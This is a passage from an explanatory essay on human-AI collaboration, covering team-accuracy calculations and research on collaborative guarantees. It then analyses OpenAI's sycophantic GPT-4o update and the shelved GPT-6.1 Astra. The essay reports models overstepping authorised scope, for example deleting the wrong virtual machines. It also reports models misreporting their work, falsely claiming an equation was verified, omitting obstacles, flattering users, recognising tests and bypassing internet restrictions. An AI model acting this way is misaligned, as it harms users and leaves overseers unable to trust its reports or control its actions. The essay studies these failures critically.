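In Kolab, steps in which the person and the agent worked at the same time tended to have lower satisfaction ratings (a correlation of −0.24), which complicates the case against turn-taking. Parallel work may take more coordination, or people may start doing things themselves when the agent disappoints them. Even someone who would rather not work alongside an agent all the time benefits from being free to interrupt it.

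### Better than the person, or better than both?

Collaborative Gym and HAS-Bench compare a team with an agent alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, cite its finding that human-AI combinations outperformed people alone on average. But Gao and colleagues reported that the combinations did not on average outperform the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, although they showed gains in content creation.

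A calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a person answers 70% of questions correctly, an AI answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 56% of questions (0.7 × 0.8), and exactly one is right on 38%. If the team tosses a coin to choose between their answers whenever they disagree, it gets 56 + 19 = 75% right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

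To beat the AI, the team has to side with the correct partner in more than about 63% (24/38) of the cases where exactly one is correct. If it always did, it would reach 94%. A team therefore needs partners who make different mistakes and some way of telling who is correct. Content creation may have gone better because partners can each contribute different parts instead of choosing between two answers.

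In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Participants did not know which kind of partner they had. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, in a workspace where both partners could edit text, choose or generate images, and chat.

People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per person than people in human pairs, but each human pair made about a third more ads in total because it had two workers (2 / 1.5 = 1.33). Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where they were shown 4.9 million times, and the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

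People sent AI partners 56% more messages than they sent human partners, edited the text themselves 73% less, and spent less of the conversation building rapport. In human-AI teams, messages about the task were associated with better ads, while in human pairs, friendly conversation was associated with higher output. Ju and Aral did not assign these communication styles at random, however, so more capable people may have written more about the task.

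Neither the people nor the AI worked alone in the experiment, so the results show what changes when an AI replaces a human partner, but not whether the team did better than its stronger member would have done alone.

### Do no harm, and help where the person is weak

If a team can lose the right answer while choosing between its members, a designer can try to limit exactly that. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, build on two requirements from their earlier work. The person proposes a set of possible answers, *H*, and the AI replies with its own set, *C*. If *Y* is the true answer, the requirements are:

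- **Limited counterfactual harm:** P(*Y* not in *C*, given *Y* in *H*) ≤ *ε*
- **Complementarity:** P(*Y* in *C*, given *Y* not in *H*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Suppose *ε* is 0.05, *δ* is 0.5, and a doctor lists two possible diagnoses. If the right diagnosis is on the doctor's list, the AI may drop it at most 5% of the time. If it isn't, the AI must add it at least half the time.

If the doctor's lists contain the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, the AI's sets will contain it in at least 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%. But for an expert whose lists contain it in 95% of cases, the guaranteed minimum is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 92.8%, which is lower than the expert achieves alone. The limit on harm therefore has to be stricter for people who are more accurate.

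An AI could meet both requirements by listing every possible diagnosis, but such a list wouldn't be useful. In the single-round version, the aim is therefore to find the smallest sets that meet both requirements.

In a longer conversation, the person may change their mind because of something the AI said, so the requirements need more precise rules. Users can choose their own. In the experiments, Noorani and colleagues counted harm on a problem if the AI left out the true answer in any round when the person's current set contained it. They counted a failure of complementarity if both sets missed it in the final round. Let *E*<sub>*t*</sub> be 1 if the failure in question occurs on problem *t*, and 0 otherwise. Over *T* problems, the aim is

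(1/*T*) Σ *E*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>harm</sup> ≤ *ε* and (1/*T*) Σ *E*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>comp</sup> ≤ *δ*.

These averages include problems where the rule doesn't apply, which makes the second requirement weaker than it looks. If a person misses the true answer in only 20% of problems, an AI that never supplies the missing answer still meets a *δ* of 0.5.

The AI estimates the probability of each answer and uses two thresholds, one for keeping the person's answers and one for adding others. After each problem, the program learns the true answer and adjusts the thresholds. The rule for the first threshold, *τ*, is

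new *τ* = max(0, *τ* + *η*(*E*<sup>harm</sup> − *ε*)),

where *η* sets the size of the adjustment. A higher *τ* makes the AI keep more of the person's answers. With *ε* at 0.05 and *η* at 0.1, a harmful omission raises *τ* by 0.095 and a problem without one lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless problems to undo the effect of one harmful one, which keeps harm near one problem in 20.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the rate of harm never exceeds *ε* + (1 + *η*)/(*ηT*), however the person behaves. With the same numbers, the bound is 6.1% over 1,000 problems but 60% over 20, so the guarantee is of little use to someone who brings only a few problems.

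In the study, 50 people each solved 20 problems with an AI. They saw an image for one second, guessed how many of a certain shape it contained by giving a range of three numbers, and revised their guess after seeing the AI's set. With one version of the AI, people whose first guess included the right answer abandoned it in 35.3% of cases when the AI's set left it out, and in 5.1% when it did not. With another version, people who had first missed the right answer found it in 35.8% of cases when the AI's set included it, and in 6.4% when it did not. Stricter limits on harm led people to abandon fewer right answers, and stricter complementarity requirements led them to recover more.

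This method needs a list of possible answers and someone who can reveal the right one afterwards. Diagnosis may meet both requirements, but writing a travel plan or a related work section meets neither. Developers can still ask the same two questions about any collaboration: how often does the agent talk people out of something they had right, and how often does it supply something they had missed?

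### Is conversation with the user a passing need?

If agents become good enough, making them better collaborators may be a waste of effort. In an October 2026 essay, Unger and Narayanan describe total automation as the dominant programme in Silicon Valley and argue against treating it as inevitable. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think that too much AI research pursues it and that collaboration raises technical problems of its own. They sketch four directions for research, including these three:

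- **Agents that show their work.** A "white-box" agent reveals its sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so a person can change them. This requires records of how people do their jobs, which are plentiful for software and scarce for law or medicine.
- **Faster agents.** A partner who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question is someone to delegate to, not to talk with. Many programmers report that supervising slow coding agents has broken their concentration.
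- **Continual joint work.** People should be able to steer an agent while it works, instead of giving an order and checking the result later.

Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine coding agents that produced only finished programs in machine code, with no source code to read. Programmers would see such agents as replacing their skills rather than extending them. Unger and Narayanan think agents in many other professions are similar now.

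*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that displays a plan as a diagram of linked steps, each assigned to an agent. The user can edit the diagram directly. They can also select part of it and describe a change in words, and the language model rewrites only that part. The user can run a single step and inspect its result before later steps use it.

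The case for autonomy is that much of this conversation makes up for agents' weaknesses. Users correct drafts that are wrong and supervise steps that may fail. As agents improve, both should become rarer, and a person who keeps intervening may do harm, as the simulated user in HAS-Bench did in 13 tasks. The earlier calculation strengthens this argument. If the AI in that example were right 98% of the time instead of 80%, then to beat the AI alone, the team would have to side with the right partner in more than 95% of the cases where exactly one was right, up from 63%, and few people could judge that well.

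But however capable an agent is, it still needs some conversation with people, because it can't know a budget that nobody has told it or give itself permission to spend the money. In HAS-Bench, clarification helped most with missing information, and only control reliably prevented unauthorised actions. Agents could learn people's preferences from records of past choices and receive standing permissions in advance. That would work for repeated, predictable decisions, but less well when people form their preferences by seeing a draft, or when circumstances change after they have given permission.

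Better agents will therefore probably reduce the need for correction much more than the need to settle goals and authority. Unger and Narayanan's proposals also overlap with the programme they oppose, because the records of human work that would train an agent to explain its steps could equally train it to carry them out alone. They note that companies are already collecting such records to train agents to work alone.

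## GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra: agreeing too much and exceeding the task

OpenAI has twice withdrawn or held back a model because it was bad at working out with users what they wanted and what it was allowed to do. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people and endorsed whatever they seemed to want. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which tended to take actions its users had not authorised.

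### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

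The sycophancy came from how OpenAI scored answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI combines several reward signals, some for accuracy or safety and others for whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

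Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A user says they are about to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer lists the risks, while a flattering one admires their courage. The primary signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, but users' approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the totals are:

- Frank answer: 0.8 + 0.4*w*
- Flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.9*w*

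The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above 0.6. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.25. Either change alone raises it to 0.45, where the frank answer still scores higher, but both together raise it to 0.7, and the model learns to flatter. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it reports that each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own.

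A thumbs-up records how someone felt about an answer, but not how following it affected their savings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human raters to make answers look better without improving them. OpenAI's first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. CollabLLM's reward accounts for two further turns of conversation, but the effects of advice can take months to appear, as when a restaurant fails. OpenAI also acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

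These explanations are the company's early assessment. The company says that thumbs-up data "likely" amplified the problem and that users' stored memories sometimes made it worse, but it gives no measurement of either effect.

### Why the tests did not stop it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

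The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measured approval, which training had also rewarded, so good results were weak evidence that the model was good for people.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to a case in which the user was at risk. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it did not use a test for sycophancy in its release decision.

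The best warning came from some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. They said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". It then promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

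### What agreement does to people

The rollback shows that OpenAI found one version too agreeable, but it doesn't show whether agreeable answers harm users. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is a relative difference, so if people endorsed 40 actions out of 100, the models would endorse about 60.

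Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Giving the same content in a more neutral tone did not change these effects, so the endorsement seems to have mattered more than the warmth.

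The experiments measured people's intentions right after the conversations, not whether they later made up with anyone. The comparison with Reddit is also limited because strangers on a forum can be harsh and have heard only one side. But the experiments don't depend on the Reddit users being right, because they compare people who talked to different chatbots.

These results limit what developers can learn from user ratings. In Overcooked and Hanabi, players could see a partner's mistake almost at once, so their complaints were informative. But when a chatbot wrongly assures a user that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault, the user doesn't see the mistake at the time. The harm comes later, and part of it falls on the sister, who can't rate the response.

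### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of a task

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article based on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two ways. It went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and it was not always honest about what it had and had not done.

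OpenAI calls the first problem "scope authorization". An agent's scope is what the user has allowed it to do, including which files, accounts and tools it may use. Reuters relayed the same two findings in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published by CNA. OpenAI confirmed its decision to shelve the model on 28 September, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

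The company had paused training of its most capable models a few days earlier, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. The article gives no failure rates or examples for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't judge how often it overstepped or how serious the results were.

In the system card (a report on safety testing) for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that the model tended to go beyond the user's intent more than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. When it couldn't find them where it looked, it stopped programs that were running and removed working files on numbers 5, 6 and 7 without asking. After the user objected, it stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on number 6 might be lost. In another case,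 it edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model will exceed its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for users, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within scope.

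A model that scores 0% on the test may still overstep in use. If a test has 100 runs and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even a 1% rate matters to someone who uses an agent all day, because the chance of at least one overstep in 100 independent tasks would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The test also covered only one kind of situation, so a model could pass it and still spend a user's money without asking.

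### What happened with GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company repeated in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that it had held back GPT-6.1 because of how the model handled the scope of its tasks and how it told users about its work.

The new version did not fully resolve the second concern. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI is investigating why.

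GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi trusts the scores less because of this, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports independent results from the startup Gray Swan, which found the lowest rate of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) in GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. This is encouraging, but reward hacking is a different problem from exceeding the task, since an agent that never cheats in this way might still do more than its user allowed.

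### Persistence without new permissions

An agent that stops at every obstacle is of little use. Jain told the Journal that OpenAI has to balance staying within scope against avoiding "laziness", which is when a model gives up as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within scope.

The agent can avoid part of this trade-off by distinguishing obstacles it can overcome with the permission it has from those that require more permission. In this example, a user has asked an agent to book a train to a meeting for no more than £80.

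| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The booking page fails to load | Try again, without troubling the user |
| The cheapest seat costs £95 | Ask before spending more |
| The user's card has expired, but a colleague's card is stored on the same computer | Leave the colleague's card alone and tell the user |
| The user has no hotel for that night | Offer to book one, but not book it unasked |

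It would be lazy for the agent to give up in the case in the first row. In all the other cases, the agent would exceed its task by going ahead, even if it meant to help.

The rule for when to ask a question, which compares the expected loss from a wrong guess with the burden of an interruption, does not fully cover permission. If the agent is 99% sure that the user would accept a £95 ticket, it may buy the ticket under that rule even though the price is over the user's limit. But the user set the limit so that they wouldn't have to watch the agent. Once the agent exceeds it because of a good guess, the user can no longer rely on any limit and has to check everything.

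Asking for approval can also cause problems, because someone who receives 20 requests in an hour will probably start approving them unread. Users can avoid some of these requests by granting wider permission in advance, such as up to £100 for any train, but only for situations they foresee.

### Disagreeing in words, staying within limits in action

The updated GPT-4o yielded to what its user wanted in the moment, while GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond what its user had agreed to. A crude fix for either problem could make the other worse. If a developer rewards an agent for resisting its user, the agent may learn to ignore the user's limits as well as their bad ideas. Rewarding deference instead may produce an agent that respects limits but praises every plan.

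The remedies conflict less if the developer treats speech and action separately. For example, a user might ask for help sharpening a furious email to a colleague, having mentioned earlier that their larger aim is to keep their shared project going. A sycophantic agent would call the email brave and make it harsher. An overreaching agent would send the colleague an apology in the user's name. A cooperative agent would say that the email will probably end the project, suggest a calmer version, and let the user decide which one to send, if any.

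Collaborators have the right to question the plan, and the GPT-4o update made the model less likely to do so. A partner who approves of everything adds no information, since it would have praised a bad plan too. But the right to object does not include the right to act on the objection unilaterally. Abraham Roth's account of joint activity does let one participant revise the plan alone, but the others can still object, which they can't do if the agent hides what it did.

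GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports may be more serious than its oversteps. The duty to keep a partner informed, which is central to joint intention theory, only helps if the information is true. A user who learns that an agent used the wrong account can usually do something about it, but if the agent reports that all went well, the user will base later work on the mistake.

Some people will object that an agent shouldn't weigh a person's long-term aims against their present wishes. Adults are entitled to send angry emails, and an assistant that keeps second-guessing them is tiresome and possibly manipulative. This objection is strong against an agent that refuses to write the email or secretly softens it, since that replaces the user's decision with the agent's, but it is much weaker against an agent that makes one honest remark before the user decides.

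### When an update replaces a familiar partner

People learn what to expect from an assistant, and an update can make that knowledge wrong overnight. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They looked at teams in which an AI gives advice and a person decides when to accept it. They found that a more accurate version can make the team worse if it introduces mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. They measure how compatible an update is with

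compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

Suppose an assistant classifies 100 invoices. The old version gets all 80 domestic ones right and all 20 foreign ones wrong. The user has noticed this, so they accept the domestic results and redo the foreign ones, and every invoice ends up correct. The new version gets 72 domestic and 18 foreign invoices right, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. But the user still accepts all the domestic results, including eight wrong ones, so the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 92%. The improvement on foreign invoices doesn't help because the user still redoes them. The new version gets 72 of the 80 invoices the old one got right, so its compatibility is 90%.

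Bansal and colleagues propose training the new version with an extra penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right. A larger penalty protects users' habits but may leave the new version less accurate than it could have been.

The GPT-4o update had no comparable score, but it could mislead people in the same way. Someone who had found ChatGPT reasonably frank would have taken its praise in late April as a sign that their idea was good. OpenAI did not announce the change proactively because it expected the change to be subtle. It admits that its release notes contained too little information. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* asks for a list of changes before each update and a way to postpone or decline it. OpenAI has promised to explain even subtle changes and to list known limitations.

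Users of GPT-6.2 may make a similar mistake. A user of GPT-6 Astra may have learned that when a report mentioned no problems, there had usually been none. A GPT-6.2 report that mentions no problems is weaker evidence that there were none, and the user can't tell this from the report itself.

Compatibility is not always desirable, however. The rollback also broke the expectations of people who had come to enjoy the flattery, and OpenAI was right to break them. Bansal and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it counts only whether an update preserves correct answers. A conversation about someone's marriage has no set of correct answers to check against, so the developer has to decide which of the model's habits are worth preserving and tell users which ones it is dropping.

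### Training choices or cooperation itself?

These failures don't necessarily count against building agents to cooperate. OpenAI dealt with the sycophancy by going back to an earlier version of the model, which had the same job. GPT-6 Astra stayed on target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol often had not, though both were built to help. If cooperation caused the failures, we would not expect models with the same purpose to differ so much. The differences suggest that the cause is training, which developers can change.

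Developers make those training choices because they have to score helpfulness somehow, and the easiest things to record are whether the user liked the answer and whether the task got done. Rewarding approval encourages flattery, as OpenAI's account suggests, and rewarding completion could encourage an agent to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around. That is a plausible explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior, but it hasn't been established. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

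Competition adds to the pressure because a company that trains its model to be frank may lose users to one that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues found that people trust flattering models more and return to them more often. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain's statement that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Shelving a more capable model the day before its annual developer conference is some evidence of that, but it is a single decision, and 17 months earlier the company had launched the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts.

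Avoiding these failures depends largely on whether developers can score the shared goal directly instead of relying on user approval or task completion. AssistanceZero could be trained on such a score because every house in its training had a blueprint. Personal advice has no equivalent, and OpenAI says that people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they did a year before the rollback. Scope is easier to check, because a developer can write down what the user allowed and compare it with what the agent did. The developer needs an independent record of the agent's actions, since an agent that oversteps may also misreport what it did.
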